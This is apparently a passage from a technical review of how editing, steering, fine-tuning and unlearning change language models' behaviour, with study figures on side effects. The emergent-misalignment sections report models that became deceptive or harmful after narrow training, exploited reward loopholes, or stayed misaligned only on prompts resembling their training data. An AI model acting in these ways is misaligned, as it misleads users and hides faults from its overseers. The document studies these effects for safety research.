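Readers could not predict c from z better than chance at any α. As α rose, the first variable became harder to recover from z, while the other two stayed almost perfectly recoverable. We would expect this if the encoder stored the first variable's rank within each class. At α = 1, moving that variable to the same rank in another class would by itself produce an error of about 0.15, assuming the reported errors are averages over the activation's 16 entries. The first variable is a cause of c, so editing c should not change it, whether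 or not the edit should change c's effects.

The method also worked well on real biographies, where the independence assumption probably doesn't hold exactly because some professions employ more men and others more women. When gender could be predicted only with close to chance accuracy, a classifier still identified the profession in about 74% of cases, compared with 61% for the best earlier method.

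### One text with two possible conversions

Even if u and c are independent, the data may not determine how a particular text should change. Let c be 0 for impolite texts and 1 for polite ones, each with probability one half. Let u be a standard normal variable that describes how confident the writer sounds. The activations could arise in either of these ways.

| | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Impolite text | (u, 0) | (u, 0) |
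| Polite text | (u, 1) | (−u, 1) |
| Polite version of (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 1) | (−1.5, 1) |

Because u and −u have the same distribution, both maps produce the same distribution of activations for polite texts, and likewise for impolite texts. Assigning politeness at random would not distinguish the maps either, since both predict the same results. But the maps give different counterfactuals for what a particular impolite text would have been if it had been polite.

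The autoencoder has the same problem. Its code can be the first entry of the activation, or that entry with its sign reversed for polite texts. Both codes are independent of politeness and allow perfect reconstruction, but they lead to different conversions.

Simai and colleagues address this ambiguity. To guarantee exact conversion, they also assume that any rearrangement of the values of u would change its distribution. If u has three values with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the assumption holds, because swapping any two values would change how often they occur. It fails if two values are equally likely. It also fails if u is continuous, because reversing the ranks of its values would leave the distribution unchanged.

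The assumption therefore fails in the paper's simulation, where u is normal. Yet the error was only 0.011 when u and c were independent, so training found nearly the right conversion even though the theory didn't guarantee it. This is probably because the network learned the simpler function, as in Map 1. That function would be wrong if the true process were Map 2.

A developer who cares only about overall rates, such as how many replies are polite, doesn't need to choose between the maps. Making a particular reply polite without changing how confident it sounds would require labels for confidence, or pairs of texts that differ only in politeness.

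## Do edits to safety-relevant behaviours spill over into others?

A developer who steers a model to invent fewer facts also needs to know whether the edit has made it more biased, more sycophantic or more likely to help with harmful requests. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, built a benchmark for this, with 18 datasets covering nine areas of behaviour. They steered five of the areas: refusal of harmful requests, two kinds of bias, and two kinds of hallucination (contradicting a supplied text and inventing unsupported facts). They measured four more areas without steering them:

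- social behaviour, which includes sycophancy, favouring certain brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations
- reasoning
- epistemic integrity, which covers common misconceptions and subtle changes to an opinion that the user wants rephrased
- normative judgement, which covers everyday morality and political views

The researchers tested Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with five steering methods. Each method derives a direction from contrasting examples, either as a difference of means or as a principal component, but the methods differ in where and how they apply it. For each combination, the researchers searched for the layer and strength that most improved the target behaviour, rejecting settings that changed next-token probabilities too much on ordinary prompts.

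Their entanglement score measures an edit's side effects:

entanglement = √[(1/n) Σ (y′_d − y_d)²]

Here y_d and y′_d are the scores on dataset d before and after steering, and the sum covers the n datasets outside the target area. Because the changes are squared, an improvement counts as much as an equal deterioration, and one large change can outweigh several small ones. With four datasets, a change of 10 points on each gives a result of 10 points, as does a change of 20 points on one and none on the others.

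Whichever behaviour was steered, social behaviour and normative judgement shifted most, by more than 10% on Llama and about 5% on the other two models. Reasoning always shifted by less than 2%. But in individual cases, social behaviours worsened by up to 76%, and steering against hallucination moved political views by up to 28% to the left or 25% to the right, depending on the model.

Suppressing refusal had widespread side effects. It consistently made the models more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations. Its effects on explicit bias and everyday morality ranged from severe on Llama to negligible on Qwen. Successful hallucination steering usually had small side effects. The main exception was steering models not to contradict a supplied text, which caused large swings in Gemma's and Llama's implicit bias and political views.

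Small side effects can also mean that an edit did little. On Gemma, four of the five methods made hallucination worse on average, and bias steering closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score on every model. The entanglement score also includes chance variation. Two independent samples of 100 answers typically differ by about 7 points if the true rate is 50% for both. Siu and colleagues mark which changes are statistically significant, but the score includes all of them.

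### Steering only the relevant prompts

Conditional steering adds the vector only when a prompt's activations are similar enough to a reference vector. Siu and colleagues compared it with steering every prompt, with and without the limit on changes to ordinary prompts. Removing the limit strengthened the edits to refusal and hallucination but often more than doubled the entanglement. For refusal, conditional steering was as strong as steering every prompt without the limit, but its entanglement was about the same as with the limit. For hallucination, it was usually the strongest of the three and added only a little entanglement.

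The drawback of conditional steering is that it needs a reliable way to recognise the relevant prompts. The bias prompts looked so much like the ordinary prompts used for calibration that the method often steered when it should not have.

Conditional steering limits which prompts receive the steering vector, but on those prompts the vector can still change several behaviours at once. Conditionally steering Llama not to contradict a supplied text made it far more biased, less accurate on moral questions and more likely to comply with harmful requests.

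### Narrow training with broad effects

The side effects of fine-tuning can reach much further. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws, which the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising Nazis or offering dangerous medical advice, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the rates of harmful answers in the original study as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, so the rate depends heavily on the questions.

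Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe the original experiment's two control datasets.

| Dataset | User's request | Assistant's answer | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary coding task | Insecure code | Yes |
| Secure | The same tasks | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose | The same insecure code | No |

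The educational data contain the same code as the insecure data, so the code alone can't explain the change. Betley and colleagues suggested that the flaws in the code imply a malicious assistant unless an educational request explains them.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong advice in each field caused broad misalignment, while correct advice did not. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had the same effect on the reasoning model o3-mini. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suspect the training draws on a representation the model already has.

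A model that wrote insecure code and was otherwise unchanged would fit the training data as well as a broadly misaligned one. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no strong run that combined similar or lower training loss with better broad alignment.

### Which behaviours change together?

A single misalignment rate doesn't show which behaviours have changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, therefore scored eight behaviours separately in eight open-weight models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets they also trained a control on the same prompts with aligned answers, and these controls barely changed. If r and r′ are the rates of a behaviour before and after training, the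 shift is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means every answer shows the behaviour. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets for five of the models.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Hallucination | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.730 | 0.438 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.406 | 0.127 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.271 | 0.005 |
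| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

In Gemma-4-31B, one of the newest models tested, deception rose while no other behaviour shifted by more than 0.07. The formula makes this rise look larger than it was. The models were already deceptive in 46% to 70% of answers before training, so a shift of 0.425 means an increase of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points.

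Fine-tuning may have affected Qwen3.8-27B less than the other models because the method could change the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers. Its result therefore may not mean that it resists misalignment. Ministral lost almost 7 points on capability tests, so some of its wrong answers may reflect lost ability.

Domingues and colleagues also compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the original eight questions. In a typical pair, the largest difference on any one behaviour was 0.28, four times what resampling the test questions would produce. They trained each combination only once, so some of this difference could come from the random seed.

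### Character as a shared cause

One explanation for these broad changes is that fine-tuning moves the model along a persona vector, a direction for a character trait. Researchers compute this vector by taking the model's mean activation on prompts that ask it to display the trait and subtracting its mean activation on prompts that ask it to suppress the trait. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), such vectors predict and control the trait shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes. If training on insecure code adds roughly the same multiple of the "evil" vector to the activations on every prompt, it amounts to steering the model towards evil, even on prompts about cooking or politics.

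*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found that these directions exist long before fine-tuning. In OLMo-3-7B, usable vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished model. The persona account might also explain some sycophancy. Kelkar and colleagues cite work by Shah and colleagues that found correlations of up to 0.87 between a persona's agreeableness and its sycophancy.

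Wang and colleagues looked for such directions with a sparse autoencoder. From its 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on wrong advice and steered with each. Adding a "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open-weight models, where steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. It traces these features to web texts about villains and domination. Successful steering alone doesn't show that fine-tuning works through these features, but the rise in their activity after training is separate evidence that it does.

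Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested for shared components more directly. They fine-tuned three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, and ranked the attention heads in each by how far they moved the model towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. They then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the original model's output.

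| Training data | Before replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These rates come from only nine prompts, and all three datasets consist of advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the shared direction may not extend beyond advice. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. In the model trained on medical advice, removing the medical-advice direction lowered misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

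Li and colleagues also found that misalignment was stronger on prompts whose activations in the original model were closer to those of the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and misalignment was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure probably overstates how well distance predicts individual answers, because the researchers averaged over groups of prompts and reported the best layer. Still, a constant shift along an evil direction would not obviously explain why misalignment fades with distance. In models prompted to act evil, misalignment did not consistently fade in this way.

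Nadaf tried to block the shared cause by removing a small subspace from Qwen2.5-14B's activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The subspace, extracted from the unmodified model, distinguishes reckless from careful speakers. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5%. But the model also no longer gave the bad advice it was trained on, so the edit was not selective. Part of that result was automatic, because the same alignment score measured both outcomes. Removing the subspace only after training eliminated about a third of the misalignment.

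### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Suppose every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters, but the developer wants the model to learn only the capitals. The answers alone can't separate the two traits. In inoculation prompting (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), the developer adds an instruction to write in Spanish, the unwanted trait, to each training example and leaves the instruction out at test time.

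Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capitals, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". When the instruction was removed, the model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. Training with an instruction about capitals instead produced a model that answered in Spanish without capitals. The separation was imperfect in GPT-4.1, because the Spanish instruction also weakened the learning of capitals. This did not happen in Qwen2.5-7B.

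Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model less. In a softmax model, the gradient that raises a correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.95, 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.05.

Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. One contained insecure code, and another contained only unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviour and displayed it without the instruction. A model can therefore learn to write insecure code while remaining broadly aligned, although ordinary training tends not to produce this result.

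Inoculation prompting has also worked in reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a loophole almost every time while the instruction was present and almost never after it was removed. Anthropic has used the method in production training, according to Dubiński and colleagues.

But Dubiński and colleagues found that this and other countermeasures can hide misalignment instead of removing it. They compared standard questions with versions that resembled the training data, such as ones that asked for the answer as a Python string.

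| Countermeasure | Model | Standard questions | Questions resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix 10% ordinary chat with 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Train on 10,000 ordinary chats after insecure code | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Give an educational reason for the insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Inoculated models had a similar weakness. After inoculated training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when given harmless instructions, including one to be a direct and honest assistant, while the original model did not. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. Repeating the inoculation prompt at test time made 21.6% of answers misaligned if another model had written the training data, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written it.

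### What does spillover prove?

An edit could spill over into another behaviour for several reasons. Each suggests a different way to remove the side effect while keeping the intended effect.

| Explanation | What should remove the spillover |
|---|---|
| Crude method | Another method, layer or strength with the same effect on the target |
| Confounded training signal | Training data in which the two behaviours vary separately |
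| Inference about character | A context that explains the same answers without implying a bad character |
| Shared internal cause | Blocking the component that both behaviours depend on |

Some of the spillover in SteeringSafety probably came from the editing method. Two methods each improved Llama's accuracy by roughly 50% on tests for invented facts, but one also made the model contradict a supplied text less often, while the other made it do so more often. If the link between these two kinds of hallucination were fixed inside the model, edits with similar effects on the first should not have had opposite effects on the second.

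*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) also found side effects that would be hard to guess from the behaviour being steered. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models comply with harmful requests more often, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AIs made them comply less often. The paper suggests that the vectors may overlap with directions involved in refusal. If so, removing the overlapping part should protect refusal without weakening the intended edit.

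Confounded data can mislead researchers about repairs as well as damage. Wang and colleagues reversed emergent misalignment with about 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery in its own experiments, but attributes most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. When the answer lengths were equalised, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

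Mixing safe examples with harmful ones in the training data can limit which prompts produce misaligned answers, but training on one bad behaviour can still cause others. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes that were poisonous for fish dishes and safe for all others. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, even though the user hadn't asked for a recipe.

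The educational control supports the explanation that the model infers character, because the answers are the same and only the apparent motive differs. Another experiment by Tan and colleagues also suggests that meaning matters. They taught a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish. An inoculation prompt that relied on these associations worked only after the model had learned them.

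However, the educational models became misaligned when a question resembled their training data, so the training may have confined the bad behaviour to certain prompts rather than leaving their character unchanged. The contrast was also absent from Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model, where 4.5% to 8.0% of answers were misaligned after educational training and 1.8% to 5.2% after training on the insecure data.

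The model might infer a character from its training data and represent that character along a persona direction, so the spillover could involve both an inference about character and a shared internal cause. To test this, researchers could train on identical answers with and without an innocent explanation, then measure misalignment and movement along the persona direction on both ordinary questions and questions that resemble the training data. If the explanation reduced misalignment without reducing the movement, that direction could not account for the drop in misalignment. If it reduced both, restoring the movement by steering should bring the misalignment back if the direction causes it.

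Some behaviours can also be changed separately, which limits how much a single shared cause can explain. Vennemeyer and colleagues, for example, could change praise with little effect on agreement. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a partial separation in Llama-3.3-70B after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The fine-tuning raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered an honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Two methods of steering with an honesty vector from the original model raised honesty to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above its level before fine-tuning, but left 24.2% and 20.8% of answers misaligned. The second method removed nearly half of the misalignment, but reduced honesty can't explain all of it.

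## Can an edit be selective without identifying every concept?

A developer can use a list of protected behaviours to choose a steering vector, as well as to check for side effects afterwards. They could look for a vector that should leave the listed behaviours unchanged. This requires a numerical score for each behaviour, such as the log odds of agreeing with a false claim, but not a list of every concept in the activation.

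Let b₁(h) be the target's score when the activation is h, and let b₂, …, b_m be the scores of the protected behaviours. The gradient gᵢ lists how fast bᵢ changes with each entry of h, so a small edit v changes bᵢ by about gᵢ·v. The developer wants

g₁·v = 1 and g₂·v = … = g_m·v = 0

Standard software can compute the gradients from the network's weights and the chosen scores, so the developer doesn't have to identify the concepts behind the activations. But the problem still has to be well-posed, meaning that a solution exists, is unique up to harmless differences, and changes little under small errors.

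### When a selective edit exists

A solution exists only if g₁ lies outside the span of the other gradients, meaning that it isn't a weighted sum of them. If it were, any edit that left the protected behaviours unchanged would also leave the target unchanged. When g₁ is outside the span, we can write g₁ = p + r, where p lies in the span and r is perpendicular to it. The edit v = r/‖r‖² then meets every condition.

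Suppose a developer wants longer replies without changing the number of sentences or the average sentence length. The log of a reply's length is the sum of the logs of these two quantities, so g₁ = g₂ + g₃ and no edit can work. If g₂ and g₃ are perpendicular and equally long, g₁ has a cosine of only 0.71 with each, so comparing behaviours two at a time would not reveal the conflict.

When a solution exists, it is usually not unique, as with the steering vectors discussed earlier. The developer can add any vector perpendicular to all the gradients and still have a solution. With 4,096 activation entries and ten independent gradients, these vectors form a 4,086-dimensional space. Choosing the shortest edit, r/‖r‖², gives a unique answer. Changing the units of the activation's entries can change which edit is shortest, but not whether an edit exists.

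### Similar behaviours need longer edits

The shortest edit has length 1/‖r‖, where ‖r‖ is the distance from g₁ to the span of the protected gradients. If g₁ has length 1, the shortest edit has length 1 when no behaviours are protected and 1/√(1 − c²) when one is, where c is the cosine between the protected behaviour's gradient and g₁.

| Cosine c | Length of edit | Largest spillover from a gradient error of length 0.1 |
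|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 0.71 |

The last column shows why the length of v matters. Suppose the developer estimates the politeness gradient as g₂ + e instead of g₂. The edit satisfies (g₂ + e)·v = 0, so politeness changes by −e·v, which can be as large as the length of e times the length of v. At a cosine of 0.99, a small error in the gradient could change politeness 71% as much as the edit was meant to change sycophancy.

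A random error would usually do much less harm. In 4,096 dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to v, so its typical effect is 1/64 of the largest possible one. Errors from confounded data are more persistent. If the estimated politeness gradient wrongly includes 0.1 times the sycophancy gradient, politeness changes by −0.1 regardless of the edit's length.

Protecting unrelated behaviours would lengthen the edit only slightly, typically by about 1% for 100 protected gradients in random directions. If a protected behaviour is closely related to the target, the developer can allow it to change somewhat. When the two gradients have a cosine of 0.99, the shortest unconstrained edit changes the protected behaviour by 0.99. Limiting that change to 0.5 requires an edit of length 3.6, about half the length needed to prevent any change.

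### Where the calculation breaks down

The gradients describe only small changes around one activation. The next term in the approximation grows with the square of the edit's length, so an edit 7.1 times as long can make that term 50 times as large. The calculation is therefore least reliable for very similar behaviours, because they need long edits.

The gradients also vary between prompts. Protecting ten behaviours on each of 500 prompts can impose 5,000 conditions, more than a vector with 4,096 entries can generally satisfy. A developer would have to either compute a single vector from average gradients and accept some spillover on individual prompts, or compute a separate edit for each prompt.

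An edit can still change unlisted behaviours, and protecting one behaviour can make it change others more. Let g₁ = (1, 0) for sycophancy and g₂ = (0.9, 0.44) for politeness. Without protection, the shortest edit is (1, 0). Protecting politeness changes it to about (1, −2.06). If humour depends only on the second entry, the first edit doesn't affect it, but the second lowers it by 2.06. If a listed behaviour is linked to the target and should change with it, the developer can set its required change to the desired amount instead of zero.

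### Protecting facts with AlphaEdit

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) imposes a similar constraint on edits to a model's weights, but it protects a list of inputs instead of a list of behaviours. If the edited layer's output for a protected input doesn't change, everything that later layers compute from that output also stays the same.

AlphaEdit changes the second weight matrix, W, of a feed-forward block. Researchers often treat this matrix as a memory. A vector called a key, k, represents a subject and relation, such as where the latest Olympic Games took place, and Wk represents the answer. To change the answer, an editor adds a matrix Δ to W so that the key for that fact produces a new output. MEMIT, an earlier method, chooses Δ by balancing errors on the new facts against errors on the facts to preserve. AlphaEdit handles the preserved facts separately:

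1. It collects keys for 100,000 randomly chosen facts from Wikipedia and makes them the columns of a matrix K₀.
2. It computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. Each is a direction in the space of keys, and its eigenvalue measures how much the preserved keys use that direction.
3. It keeps the directions with eigenvalues below 0.01 and builds a matrix P that projects any key onto them.
4. It allows only edits of the form ΔP. Since PK₀ is approximately zero, (W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀, so the preserved facts keep nearly the same outputs.
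5. It finds the edit that best produces the new answers, with penalties for large edits and for changes to facts it edited earlier.

If PK₀ were exactly zero, the protection would be exact for this layer. But eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice, so Fang and colleagues use a cutoff.

For a first edit with one key k₁, let δ be the desired change in the output. The formula then simplifies to

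ΔP = δ(Pk₁)ᵀ / (1 + ‖Pk₁‖²)

The edit achieves a fraction ‖Pk₁‖²/(1 + ‖Pk₁‖²) of the desired change. If P removes exactly the span of the preserved keys, ‖Pk₁‖ is the distance from the new key to that span, so it plays the same role as ‖r‖ above. At a distance of 3, the edit achieves 90% of the change, but at 0.3 it achieves only 8%. The output for another key k changes in proportion to Pk₁·Pk, so the edit also changes facts outside the preserved list if their keys are similar to the new one.

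Fang and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, a benchmark in which each edit replaces a true fact with a false one. The table gives scores after 2,000 edits. The last column covers facts about similar subjects, for which the model's answers should have stayed the same.

| Model | Method | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 8B | None | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
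| | MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |
| GPT-J | None | 16.2% | 18.6% | 83.1% |
| | MEMIT | 98.6% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 96.4% | 75.5% |

AlphaEdit preserved similar facts better than MEMIT did, but its score on this measure still fell by more than 20 points on LLaMA3. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the 100,000 protected facts need not include the facts tested.

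*AlphaSteer* (2025) applies the same idea to steering a model towards refusal. It adds λΔh to an activation h, so the steering vector depends on the prompt. The matrix Δ is learned so that Δh is almost zero for a sample of harmless prompts. Like AlphaEdit, the method protects listed inputs, so it gives no guarantee about side effects on the prompts it steers.

### Where the protection fails

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed the main CounterFact scores on the three original models. The method also succeeded on 99.8% of edits to Qwen2.5-3B, but on only 48.9% for Phi-3 and 45.3% for Gemma-2. An edit counts as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so a model that favoured neither would score about 50%. For Gemma-2, Suresh and Hariharan suspect a normalisation step that rescales the output of the feed-forward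 block, whereas AlphaEdit assumes that a change to W passes directly into the residual stream.

Suresh and Hariharan also extended the test from 2,000 edits to 10,000 on four models. At 5,000 edits, success had fallen to between 48% and 49% in all four, but by 10,000 it had recovered to 97.8% in GPT-J and 69.4% in Llama3-8B. The fall could have happened because the edits used up the free directions, but that alone would not explain the recovery. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether GPT-J's recovery was real or an artefact of the evaluation.

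Unlisted abilities also deteriorated. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama3-8B's score fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 over 10,000 edits. Its score on a test of when to refuse requests fell sharply after about 5,000 edits. After only 2,000 edits, the models wrote incoherent text, though their probability-based scores were high. A fault in the released code may have contributed, and the researchers could not separate its effect from that of the edits.

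### Does knowing where a fact is help to change it?

AlphaEdit limits how an edit changes a layer, but someone still has to choose the layer. The natural choice is the layer that stores the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this choice in 2023 with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model becomes less likely to give the answer. The experimenter then restores the original activations at one place and measures how much of the answer's probability returns.

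For 652 facts in GPT-J, the researchers compared this tracing measure with how well the editing method ROME worked at the same layer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing measure raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason is that editing success varied little, with an average score above 96% at every layer tested except the last. So the result is stronger evidence that ROME could write a new answer at almost any layer than that tracing had located the facts wrongly. The researchers did find a relationship when they made the editing task resemble the tracing test, but always choosing an early or middle layer still worked better than following the tracing results.

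The choice of editing method can make a location look special. Wang and Veitch used probes to select 16 of 1,024 attention heads for truthfulness, and simple steering vectors worked far better on those heads than on random ones. But when they optimised edits to single heads, five of 24 chosen at random worked as well as training the full model, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

How closely causal tracing matches editing success also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured this in two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. The correlation across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where editing worked well over a much wider range of layers than tracing suggested.

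In these studies, the researchers had to infer where the model stored each fact. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, controlled the location by adding synthetic facts to Qwen2.5-7B through known sets of weights. A localisation score identified the right set with an AUROC of 0.981, but the place where a fact was stored was the better place to remove it for only 17 of 36 targets. One of the two options, a low-rank adapter, was better for 35 of the 36. If each option stored half the facts, as the paired design suggests, then with the adapter better for 35, the number of matches had to be 17 or 19. The adapter was therefore the better place to edit almost regardless of where the fact was stored.

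Qian and colleagues instead rank groups of weights by the predicted effects of the actual update, using the same first-order approximation as the calculation above. They take the predicted forgetting, subtract the larger of the predicted harms to retained and protected behaviour, and divide the result by a measure of unspecific change. In their full method, they also reconsider the choice of weights partway through training. Compared with ten other selection methods under two training objectives, the full method scored higher in 19 of 20 comparisons, but it beat randomly chosen weights by only 0.005 under one objective and 0.007 under the other. Random choice beat seven of the nine remaining methods under both objectives.

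*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that four localisation methods did no better than untargeted edits. In one test, edits guided by SAE-style features resisted attempts to recover the removed knowledge, but so did several edits to random features. The random edits had removed less knowledge, so the test could not separate the effect of where the edits were made from the effect of the editing procedure.

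Knowing where facts were stored did help when researchers forced the facts into separate weights. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) further trained two OLMo models on invented personal details. They divided the people into six groups, three to be forgotten and three to be retained, and let each group's data update only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights.

They then measured whether unlearning methods changed the right weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, none of the three existing methods scored above 0.515. A simple method given the correct list of weights scored 0.915. It removed the addresses at least as well as the others, preserved the facts meant to be kept, and its removal was the hardest to reverse with further training. However, one existing method removed the addresses almost as well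 despite its near-chance score, and its removal of phone and driver's licence numbers was just as hard to reverse as the simple method's.

Boglioni and colleagues also found that AlphaEdit could not separate facts of similar form. Stronger settings lowered performance almost equally on the facts to forget and the facts to retain. The distance condition would predict this result if the keys were too similar.

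### Training a network so that its parts are separable

The masks in LACUNA come from gradient routing, a method for deciding during training where a network will learn something. The method, described in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), leaves the network's ordinary computation unchanged but multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the training example. A mask of 1 lets a gradient through and a mask of 0 blocks it. If the mask blocks every route except one group of neurons, the example changes only the weights that feed those neurons.

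In one experiment, researchers trained a 303-million-parameter model and routed updates for the token "California" to the first entry of the residual stream across 13 layers. Raising that entry made the model write about California. Because the researchers had chosen the entry, they didn't have to search for it afterwards. But it also promoted "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed there, so choosing a location for a concept did not keep related concepts out.

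This tendency, which Cloud and colleagues call absorption, is useful when labels are incomplete. Once a region has learned something useful from the labelled examples, it also helps to predict similar unlabelled ones, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing. They tested this by training a small model on children's stories and trying to remove its ability to handle stories about trees and forests. When some of these stories had no label, deleting the dedicated neurons removed more of the ability than filtering out the labelled stories before training. Performance on other stories also got worse, and the decline grew with the amount of routed data.

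They also trained a 700-million-parameter model and routed 20 tokens related to virology to a small set of neurons. Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on general text, so the deletion alone was not selective. The researchers then trained the model briefly on general text and tested whether it could relearn virology from two examples. The loss remained 0.18 higher on virology texts and 0.03 higher on general text.

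Selective gradient masking changes the procedure to limit this damage. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) divide each layer's weights into a small "forget" part and a large "retain" part, then treat the training data in three ways.

| Training text | Change to the computation | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | None, but block updates to the retain part | Forget part |
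| Confidently labelled as wanted | Set the forget part to zero | Retain part |
| Unlabelled | None | Both parts |

After training, they permanently set the forget part to zero. The second row matters because it trains the model on wanted text in the state the model will be in after the edit. This procedure directly optimises performance after the full deletion, at least on text like the training data, whereas a gradient calculation only predicts the effect of a small edit.

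Shilov and colleagues used the method to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, the forget part had one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons. They compared the method with filtering biology articles out of the training data, and with stricter filtering that also excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much less computing an ordinary model would need to match each method's loss, so a higher number means worse performance.

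| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter biology and related sciences | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models improved on general topics because the training time saved by filtering went to those topics. Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter and did little harm to general knowledge, but it harmed knowledge of the related sciences much more than filtering biology alone did. Some of that loss is hard to avoid, since medicine relies on biology.

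The removal was also hard to reverse. The model needed further training on 92 million tokens of biology text to match the ordinary model's loss, the same number as after strict filtering. A model treated with RMU, a method that disrupts a finished model's representations of unwanted text, needed only 13 million.

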